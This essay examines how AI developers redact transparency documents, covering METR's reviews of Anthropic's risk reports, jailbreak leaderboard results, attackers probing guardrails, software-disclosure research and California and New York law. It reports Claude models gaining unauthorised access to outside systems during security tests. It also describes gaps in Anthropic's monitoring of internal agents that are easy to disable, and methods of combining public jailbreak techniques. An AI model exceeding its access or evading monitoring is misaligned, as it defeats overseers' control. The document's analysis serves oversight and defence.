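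Another redaction in the August report is easier to defend. As rud.is (2026) describes, Anthropic publicly admits that its monitoring misses some of the work AI agents do inside the company, and that there are simple ways to disable it. The specific weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version, because Anthropic wants to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Anthropic has thus identified a guardrail and a way publication could weaken it, since a later model might learn from the text how to avoid being watched. Readers still learn that the monitoring has gaps. The monitoring system had also undergone an outside check of sorts earlier in the year, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking it and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

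### When most of the evidence is missing

METR's next assessment was much larger. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR used internal data and interviews with staff to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

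Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, according to METR's redaction summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026). The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

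Anthropic said it redacted the material because it was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish expanded on this. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about.

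The safety argument may well be right, but it always coincides with the company's commercial interest, since on this view anything that would help a rival catch up is also dangerous to publish. Readers therefore can't tell which motive led to a redaction made for this reason. With a bypass, safety and commercial interest can conflict, because a company may have to withhold a weakness even when customers would reward it for being frank.

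METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. That is a bigger problem here than it was in 2025, because METR was unsure what much of the redacted evidence meant. For example, it saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. One reviewer can settle whether a passage contains a trade secret, but other experts also need to see evidence that is open to several readings, so a company that withholds this much should give more than one reviewer access.

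METR compared the public version of the August Risk Report with the private version and other internal data, which ordinary readers could not do. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how precisely METR could explain the difference. Readers therefore know roughly which way the public report was misleading, but not by how much.

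The finding is also relevant to whether Anthropic must call in outside reviewers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought the company had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The July rules require Anthropic to send a significantly redacted Risk Report to at least one outside reviewer if the report covers a model past this threshold.

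### Whether a reviewer can afford to disagree

An obvious objection is that METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, so it has a reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But it acknowledges that the companies it has worked with, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have given it access to models and tokens (credit for running them), which it also uses for its own research.

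METR has been unusually frank about how working with AI companies affected what it published. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Any participant could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned such changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

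The right to leave silently is the most damaging of these terms. If a company could drop out because the findings were bad, readers of the final report can't tell whether it covers the whole industry or only the companies that were content with what METR found. Requiring METR to name any company that withdrew might have made companies more reluctant to join, but the public would have learned much more.

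The terms have changed from one review to the next.

| METR's review | What the company could do to METR's text | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Anthropic | Read it before publication, on an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | No changes |
| March 2026, Anthropic | Redact it or veto publication altogether | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
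| May 2026, Anthropic | Redact it or veto publication altogether | No redactions |
| May 2026, four companies | Redact or anonymise the company's own information, or withdraw silently, but not block the final report | Some supporting details removed |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Redact any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions on risk | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

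METR gained more freedom to say what it thought, but in November it could show readers much less of the evidence. A reviewer needs both freedoms, because readers who can't see the evidence have to take the verdict on trust, and a company that can veto the evidence may keep it from ever being published.

METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. It called the evidence in one report inadequate while Anthropic still had a veto, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, it said another report understated the pace of acceleration. Objecting puts the relationship at some risk, so METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its approvals. Its 2025 finding that the redactions were justified is useful, but it would be more convincing from someone with nothing to lose by disagreeing.

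Outsiders with no such relationship are freer to criticise but usually learn less. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. There was a fourth, and Anthropic (2026) explains that its first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, had missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, when having to assemble transcripts for METR made them look at the records again.

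A dependent reviewer is therefore much better than none, and a publisher can reduce the dependence by agreeing the terms before the reviewer reads anything. A bank that hires a security firm to check the redactions in its own document could pay the full fee in advance, whatever the verdict. It could give up any right to block publication, keep only the right to remove named secrets, and let the firm say publicly if it quits. The firm might need only one page to state how much the bank cut, whether the bank's reasons were sound, and which of the document's conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see.

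## Whether attackers gain from published documents

People who want to publish details of guardrails and people who want to withhold them disagree mainly about how much a transparency document helps attackers. This depends on whether attackers would have learned the same things anyway, whether knowing a guardrail's design makes them more successful, and whether defenders gain more from the document than attackers do. There is some evidence on each point, but most of it comes from related fields such as software security. Nobody appears to have published a study of attackers using an AI transparency document.

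### What misusers have relied on

The best record of how people misuse AI comes from the companies whose models they use. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all investigate suspicious activity and publish some of what they find. Their reports mention plenty of public material that attackers used, but most of it concerns attack tools or the attackers' targets, not AI guardrails.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) has several examples. Some attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 real software flaws, packaged so that an AI model could consult it while examining code. The Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun had gathered the flaws between 2010 and 2016. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, and to check sample exploits. Other groups used scripts from the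 code-sharing site GitHub to open AI accounts in bulk. To get past guardrails, some attackers simply lied to the model about who they were and why they were asking.

These sources include no transparency documents. Google also classified the AI-related behaviour it saw using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and it listed nothing under reconnaissance, the category that would cover reading a target's technical documents.

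The newest entries in the WooYun collection are about ten years old, and the companies concerned have presumably fixed most of the flaws, but the collection can still teach a model what programmers' mistakes look like. A large enough set of published guardrail failures might help attackers in the same way long after each one was fixed.

Microsoft has seen attackers use language models to research publicly reported flaws. OpenAI's investigators mostly describe people adding AI to work they already did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make its existing routine more efficient. According to OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title, attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and some use different models for different parts of an operation. An attacker who can take a refused request to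 another model has less need to study how the first model's guardrail works.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the closest case to an attacker reading a failure-mode disclosure. A criminal linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group appeared to scrape reports submitted to bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. The criminal used the reports to study particular companies before attacking them. These reports resemble failure-mode disclosures because they describe how a named organisation's systems went wrong, so at least one attacker evidently thought such documents were worth reading.

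The same report describes other people who studied official publications thoroughly. One group in China ran 13 AI agents that collected material from websites, including public American military and government sites. Another Chinese user, who was trying to identify a component of a foreign microwave weapon and its supplier, searched more than a dozen databases and drafted public disclosure requests to a military office. The length of a 200-page system card wouldn't deter people this thorough.

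Attackers mostly learned about guardrails by testing them, though. One AI lab wanted to extract Claude's private reasoning to train its own model. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. The Chinese company Zhipu switched from Claude Fable after the model's cyber safeguards got in the way. It moved to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. A published comparison of guardrails could have helped with that choice, but so could an afternoon of testing the models. Anthropic doesn't mention a system card in any of these cases.

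State-backed groups may be starting to take more interest in the models themselves. In February Google (2026) had seen no direct attacks by such groups on frontier models or generative AI products. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* reports that by September Google had found one group, whose targets match Chinese strategic interests, "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". Anyone looking for such vulnerabilities has a reason to read system cards, though there is no public evidence that this group has done so.

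### How much the lack of cases proves

These reports don't rule out that attackers use transparency documents, because an AI company can see what people ask its model but usually can't see what they read beforehand. Somebody who learns from a system card which kind of request caused trouble in testing, and then tries it, will look much like somebody who had the same idea unaided.

A real effect could easily go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of serious misusers had learned something useful from a system card, and that investigators would notice this one time in ten. Each case study would then have a 0.5% chance of mentioning a system card. There would be about an 82% chance that none of forty case studies mentioned one, even though, on average, two of the forty misusers had learned something useful from one.

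The published cases also aren't typical, as Anthropic warns, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Only one involved Fable or Mythos, the models with the strongest guardrails and the ones attackers have most reason to study. And developers have little incentive to announce that their documents helped an attacker.

Developers could look for better evidence in records they already have. Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarised each one. It could search accounts like these for uploaded copies of its system cards, or for phrases taken from them. A match would be the first direct evidence that someone misusing a model had consulted a system card. Finding no matches would be mildly reassuring, because many attackers now have an AI model do all their reading.

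The cases so far suggest that publishing what a guardrail refuses gives attackers little, because they can find that out by sending requests and seeing which are refused. The cases provide much less evidence about facts that attackers can't learn this way, such as a gap in a company's internal monitoring or a group of contractors whose conversations go unfiltered.

### What testers learn by attacking

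Skilled testers who study a guardrail and adapt to it usually get through eventually. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports a 100% success rate across frontier models, although safety improvements have made the attacks much harder. That rate reflects the testers' skill and persistence as well as anything they knew about the design. We can't tell how much that knowledge helped without comparing them to an equally skilled team that knew less.

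FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four leading models in July 2026 and published the most useful comparison of guardrails in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented bypass techniques and built software that combined them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, in five areas of serious misuse that included biological and cyber attacks. They called a bypass universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

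| Result | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Universal bypasses from random combinations | 63 and 18 | None |
| Universal bypasses from expert-guided combinations | 385 and 231 | None |
| Estimated cost of finding one | About $58 and $278 | Over $14,200 |

The cost is what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a universal bypass by random search. The search never succeeded on the two stronger models, so for them $14,200 is only a lower limit on the cost of that method.

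All four models faced the same public techniques, but the cost of breaking them varied by a factor of more than 200, so the quality of the guardrails clearly mattered a great deal. Whatever the makers of the weaker models kept secret did not stop attacks built from public material. The two models that withstood the attacks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish long system cards. A company can therefore describe its guardrails at length and still have good ones. Four models are far too few to show that openness made the guardrails good, and FAR.AI credits more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence.

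FAR.AI did not test transparency documents, so its results can't show whether a system card would have made the stronger models easier to break, but they do show roughly where a card could matter. An attacker who can find a universal bypass for $58 can save at most $58 by reading about the guardrail first, while a good hint could save thousands of dollars against a model that has withstood a $14,200 search. Developers with strong guardrails therefore have more reason to check their documents carefully than developers with weak ones, who should spend the time improving their guardrails.

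General expertise in attacks made a large difference on the weaker models, where 500 expert-guided combinations produced between 6 and 13 times as many universal bypasses as 1,000 random ones. On the stronger models, the experts found none either. Someone who also knew the particular guardrail might have done better, and the debate over publishing needs a comparison of these two kinds of attacker.

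The stronger models can still be jailbroken, and a buyer would be badly mistaken to assume that no jailbreak exists because none was found. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its tests left out the more complex ones that adapt as they go. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Obscurity when attackers have AI

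Anthropic argues that "security through obscurity" no longer works for computer systems connected to the internet, now that attackers have AI. Attackers used to spend time working out an unfamiliar or oddly configured network, and some moved on to an easier target. An AI model can now make sense of the network for them.

Google describes a similar change in how attackers find flaws. Criminals planned to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, and Google is highly confident that an AI model helped them find it and write the exploit. The flaw was a mistaken assumption the developer had built in about what to trust. Ordinary scanning software tends to miss such mistakes because they don't crash the program, but a language model can infer what the developer intended and detect where the code contradicts it.

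Only part of this applies to AI guardrails. The administration tool was open source, so a model could read its code. Outsiders can't read a classifier on a developer's own servers, so secrecy about its design probably still slows an attacker somewhat. Secrecy helps much less when people can download the model, along with any guardrails built into it.

### What followed when people published software flaws

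Researchers have studied how publication affects attacks for much longer in software than in AI. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) compared attacks on software flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. They measured attacks using alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which monitor company networks for suspicious activity.

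After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. The effect was larger when many flaws were coming out at once, perhaps because attackers knew that defenders were busy. The flaws were not assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

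Attacks can do much more harm if they come earlier, even when the total stays the same. Suppose a flaw attracts 100 attacks in all, and a company installs the fix on day 30. If 10 attacks arrive before then under limited disclosure and 40 under full disclosure, full disclosure quadruples the number that hit an unprotected system. If the company had installed the fix before anyone published, none of the attacks would have worked.

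In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew of them. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks on the same flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides can cite these figures. Keeping a flaw secret did not protect the people whom a few well-informed attackers were already targeting, but disclosing it drew in many less capable attackers. The figures can't show how often secrecy works, because the study looked only for flaws that someone had already found and used.

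Disclosure also prompts companies to act. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that it made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This matters less for a system card, because the company publishing it already knows about the weakness. Readers can still press the company to act, as they did over Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5. Anthropic dropped that policy, but repairing a weakness that nobody understands would take much longer.

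### Patches that attackers can and can't read

A software patch often reveals the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. A software company therefore can't keep a flaw secret for long once it releases the fix, which may be part of the reason full disclosure didn't change the total number of attacks in Mitra and Ransbotham's data. But when an AI developer retrains a classifier on its own servers, attackers have no new version to download. They may notice that some requests no longer work, but they learn much less from that.

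An AI developer that doesn't disclose a weakness can therefore probably keep attackers from learning about it for longer than a software company could. This strengthens the case for withholding the details until there is a fix.

The comparison with software favours publishing once the flaw is fixed. Many software customers take weeks or months to install a patch, and attackers who read about the flaw target them in the meantime. A developer that hosts its own model can apply the fix for every user at once, so a complete fix leaves attackers little to exploit.

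Hall and colleagues describe a norm in security that researchers who publish an attack should also contribute something beyond it, such as a way to fix the problem or a lesson for people designing other systems. AI developers could do the same when they disclose failure modes. A disclosure that describes only the failure is about as useful to an attacker as one that includes these additions, but it gives defenders much less to act on.

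### Less time between disclosure and attack

Attackers now act on disclosures much faster than when most of this research took place. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, calculated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, a small minority of those disclosed.

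VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had exploited about 29% of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day their CVE entries appeared, up from about 24% in 2024. For those flaws, the public entry can't have prompted the first attack.

Most of the fall in Mandiant's figures came before AI could reliably write exploits, so AI can't be the main cause. AI is likely to speed attackers up further. Microsoft (2026) reports that AI is "compressing attack timelines" and advises security teams to prepare for both attackers and defenders to work at machine speed. Anthropic found criminals using AI to try to attack systems before their owners installed newly released patches.

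One experiment measured how much a published description helps an AI attacker. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known software flaws. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it was given their CVE descriptions, and 7% of the same flaws when it wasn't.

That effect is very large, but it probably overstates what a system card would do. A CVE description identifies a specific flaw in one program, whereas a card usually describes a weakness in general terms. GPT-4 was also much worse than current models at finding flaws by itself. In 2026 Anthropic identified a group in China whose AI agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month, without being given descriptions of them.

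Better AI makes hints about a guardrail's weakness more useful, because a model can turn a vague description into many specific attempts, which used to take an expert. Leaving worked examples out of a document therefore protects the guardrail less than it once did. Better AI also makes hints less necessary, because the same model can search for the weakness without one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for guardrails, but the first probably is when the search takes a lot of resources and the hint is specific.

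Companies need to rethink their deadlines for fixes. A company that publishes a hint and expects to have a fix within a month is assuming that attackers will take longer than that to use the hint. This was reasonable when the average delay was 63 days, but not now that it is five.

Publicity can also encourage imitators. In September 2026 Google predicted that publicity around one criminal group and the open-source release of its malware would probably lead others to copy the group, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Although this was only a forecast about malware, it suggests that developers should be careful about describing an attack as a great success, as well as about publishing working code.

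### How two graduates rebuilt GPT-2

People have also rebuilt an AI model from a published description. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper explaining how it had built the model but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own version of the same size.

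The paper had explained that OpenAI took its training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted for. Gokaslan and Cohen collected a similar set of pages. They adapted the published code of Grover, a model that both wrote and detected fake news, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They had no previous experience with language models, and one reason they gave for releasing theirs was that if they could build it, other people could too. OpenAI released its own full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

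OpenAI had withheld the model but published how to build it, and the model stayed secret for about six months. A transparency document can likewise reveal something its author meant to keep secret, if readers have the skill and money to follow the description. After removing a classifier's weights and thresholds from a draft, a reviewer should still check whether the remaining text explains how to build a close copy, which an attacker could use to practise in private.

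The comparison is limited because Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to reproduce a model, not get past a guardrail, and they could use public web pages in place of OpenAI's data. A copy of a classifier trained on different examples would probably make some different mistakes, so a bypass that worked on the copy might fail on the original. Secrecy also failed in their case without any sign that the failure did harm.

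### What defenders do with what they read

Defenders can also copy from published descriptions. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack for which defences already exist. Other developers use those defences in their products and the methods are public, so the makers of the weaker models could have learned from their competitors' publications how to improve their own defences.

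Other developers evidently hadn't adopted the published defences by July 2026, at least not well enough. Publishing a defence makes it available to them but doesn't make them spend money on it. FAR.AI hopes its ranking will do that by showing buyers and governments which developers are behind. It gave its full findings to all the companies before publication and left operational details out of the public version, which revealed that the guardrails were weak without explaining how to bypass them.

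It's easier to find examples of honest readers gaining from transparency documents than of attackers doing so, but this may be partly because researchers quickly publish anything alarming they find in a system card, while attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Customers' gains are also hard to see. Nobody seems to have counted how many companies added a protection, or chose a different product, because of something they read in a system card. Without that figure, even a successful two-team test of a draft would measure only what attackers gain from it.

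## How the review fits beside legal sign-off

California requires the largest AI developers to publish certain facts and limits what they may black out, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. These developers therefore can't decide what to publish only by weighing what attackers and honest readers would gain. Both a lawyer and a security reviewer have to read the draft before release. They need to work together because cutting text to protect a guardrail can make a true statement misleading, and a caveat added to satisfy the lawyer can point an attacker to a weakness.

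### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, a way to contact the developer, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own published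 safety framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. A system card that contains all of this counts as the report.

Little of the required information would help an attacker by itself, though the security reviewer should compare the list of supported languages with any published list of tested ones. The act requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so most of the sensitive detail about testing can be left out.

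SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Nor may large developers mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too.

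Developers may redact the documents they publish under these rules only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

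These grounds are narrower than Anthropic's own policy, which also mentions "other confidential business information". A fact can be confidential without being a trade secret, so a lawyer can't approve a redaction in a legally required document just because company policy allows it.

The duty to explain covers redactions but apparently not omissions. If a developer's summary never mentions an awkward test, there is no redaction to explain. METR encountered the same problem in May, when it reviewed a section that had no redactions but relied on evidence readers couldn't see. The lawyer's main protection against such omissions is the ban on misleading statements, which applies whether the developer redacts a fact or never mentions it.

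Contracts can also restrict what a developer discloses. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often use other companies' confidential information under non-disclosure agreements, and that the right to redact applies only to published documents, not to what a developer sends the state. Even in published documents, the California Legislature protected only "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which on its face leaves out a supplier's. The lawyer should find out what suppliers expect before drafting starts.

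Only the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and only against a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The publicity is probably a greater risk to the developer than the penalty.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's law is very similar to California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act and copied California's redaction rule almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed this final version, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Some differences between the two states' laws affect what a reviewer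 has to do.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer establishes it or has good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
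| New duties | A state department recommends changes to the definitions | A new state office can make rules and consider further publication requirements |

The words "in detail" matter because both states require the framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft, and that section could help a thief. A developer that wrote a general paragraph for California may have to say more for New York, and will then need to redact on cybersecurity grounds more often.

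Incident reports don't need the same review, because they go to state offices and are exempt from public records requests. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Holding such a report back for a security review of its wording could easily break the law and would gain the company very little.

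European and US federal rules similarly separate the facts companies disclose from the sensitive details they may withhold. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors. They may omit technical details about their response and weaknesses where publishing these would impede the response or the repair.

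Congress may override the state laws. No federal statute had done so by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

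An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those auditors could have read everything the public version left out.

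A company planning its 2027 releases should assume that both state laws will apply and that others may follow. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In Utah, for example, a state representative plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

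### What the lawyer asks and what the security reviewer asks

For each statement in a draft, the lawyer asks whether the company is required or allowed to publish it, and whether it is true. The security reviewer asks what a hostile reader could do with it. Their answers can differ a lot, as these invented examples show.

| Draft statement | Lawyer's view | Security reviewer's view | What to do |
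|---|---|---|---|
| The model supports 12 languages | California requires it | Harmless unless readers can compare it with a list of tested languages | Publish it, and test the remaining languages |
| One pattern of request often gets past the biology filter, and there is no fix | The summary must reflect the result but needn't give the pattern | Very useful to an attacker | Report the weakness in general terms, redact the pattern and label the redaction |
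| The safeguards stop all known jailbreaks | Probably false | No help to an attacker | Correct it |
| The product uses version 3 of a named supplier's open model | The contract may forbid it | An attacker could practise on a copy | Check the contract, then ask whether customers need the name |

A security reviewer working alone would approve the claim about jailbreaks, even though that claim is the most likely to get the company into legal trouble. Without a security reviewer, a lawyer might approve the request pattern, because it is true and nothing forbids publishing it.

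The lawyer should read the document again after the last security edit, because an edit can make an accurate claim misleading. Suppose a draft states that a filter blocked 96% of harmful requests in nine of the model's 12 languages, and the security reviewer deletes the part about languages. The figure is still correct, but a customer who writes in one of the other three languages will now think it applies to them. If the lawyer had already approved the earlier version, nobody would notice the problem.

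It is just as easy to disclose too much. A lawyer worried about misleading readers may add a list of every condition the testers didn't cover, which would show attackers where to look for weaknesses. A sentence such as "We have not yet tested every language the model supports" warns customers without listing the untested languages.

The company also needs a rule for qualifications that it can't publish even in general terms. The safest rule is to withdraw the claim that needs qualifying. A developer may have a good reason for each redaction and still mislead readers if it redacts all the evidence against its conclusion and publishes all the evidence for it. SB 53 allows redactions, but it doesn't exempt them from its ban on misleading statements.

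### Triggers and roles

The workflow below is a proposal based on these laws and on terms AI companies have agreed with outside assessors. A company will probably need to change it after trying it on a few documents.

A new model or product should trigger a full review, as should a substantial modification or the first description of a guardrail. An ordinary update, such as a new entry in a card's change log, needs only a short review, in which the reviewers read the changes and check whether they reveal something when combined with the old text. Blog posts and conference talks that describe a guardrail also need a short review, because attackers can read or watch them.

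Five people take part in a full review:

- The author writes the draft and lists its factual statements.
- The guardrail owner, usually an engineer, confirms the technical statements and works out which weaknesses the team can fix before release.
- The security reviewer applies the review steps. This person should not have written the document or built the system.
- The lawyer checks the legal duties, the contracts and the accuracy of the final wording.
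- A senior executive decides disputes. The executive should not be in charge of the launch or of communications, because both jobs reward people for a document that looks good and comes out on time.

### A timetable for a large release

A long system card needs about four weeks, most of it while the author is still writing.

| Working days before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 | The lawyer lists what laws and contracts require. The guardrail owner lists known weaknesses and starts on the fixes. |
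| 15 | The author sends both reviewers a nearly complete draft. |
| 8 | The reviewers return their comments and try to agree on each flagged statement with the author. |
| 6 | The executive decides whatever is still in dispute. |
| 4 | The author circulates the revised document, and both reviewers reread all of it. |
| 1 | Both reviewers approve the exact file, including its captions and file name. |
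| 0 | The company publishes the document and releases the model. |

The security reviewer can finish their share of the work in the seven working days the timetable allows. Suppose a 200-page card contains 1,500 factual statements. Spending 30 seconds on each takes 12.5 hours, and if 60 of them need a further half hour each, that adds 30 hours. The total is 42.5 hours, or a little over five working days. Late test results will disrupt this schedule, so the author should mark the gaps in the draft and send the missing results separately.

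SB 53 requires the company to publish the report by the time it releases the model. If the review runs late, the company has to delay the release, break the law or publish text that nobody has checked properly.

By default, the company should publish any statement the security reviewer hasn't objected to by the deadline. Otherwise, a reviewer who is unsure can block a statement simply by not replying. The exceptions should be few and agreed in advance, such as descriptions of weaknesses that nobody has fixed. If the reviewer misses the deadline for one of these, the company leaves out the detail and publishes a general statement instead.

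### What to record about each redaction

California and New York require a developer to keep the information it redacts and to publicly describe and justify each redaction. An internal record should contain more, so that someone can later judge whether the decision to redact was right. This example concerns an invented gap in a developer's internal monitoring.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Redacted text | One sentence in section 6, with the full wording in a restricted file |
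| Guardrail at risk, and how | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the sentence names a tool whose activity nobody checks |
| Legal ground | The developer's cybersecurity |
| Discoverability and attacker's gain | An outsider couldn't find it by probing; high gain for someone already inside the network |
| What honest readers lose | They learn that there is a gap but can't judge its size |
| Public label | "One sentence removed. It names an internal tool with incomplete monitoring. Reason: our cybersecurity." |
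| Who has seen the full version | The outside evaluator and the board's safety committee |
| Who asked, who decided, who disagreed | The security reviewer asked, the lawyer agreed, and the author wanted to publish the number of affected systems |
| Next review | When the fix is in place, or on March 1 if that comes first |

The second row matters most because it tests whether a redaction protects a guardrail or only the company's reputation. The dissent is also worth recording, because the author may have had the better idea. Here the company could publish the number of affected systems without naming the tool, so readers could judge the size of the gap.

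A complete set of these records is a list of the company's worst unfixed weaknesses, and a thief would find it more useful than any system card. The company should give as few people access as it can and store the redacted wording separately from the reasons. It has to protect the records for at least five years. Without them, the company can't show that a redaction was necessary, so it should keep them even though some lawyers may want to write down as little as possible in case a court orders the company to hand them over. That possibility is a reason to write the records carefully.

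### Who decides when the reviewers disagree

The lawyer should have the last word on what the law requires and on whether the final text is misleading. A security reviewer who objects to a required statement can propose more general wording or a redaction on a permitted ground, but can't veto the statement. The executive decides everything else and gives reasons in writing.

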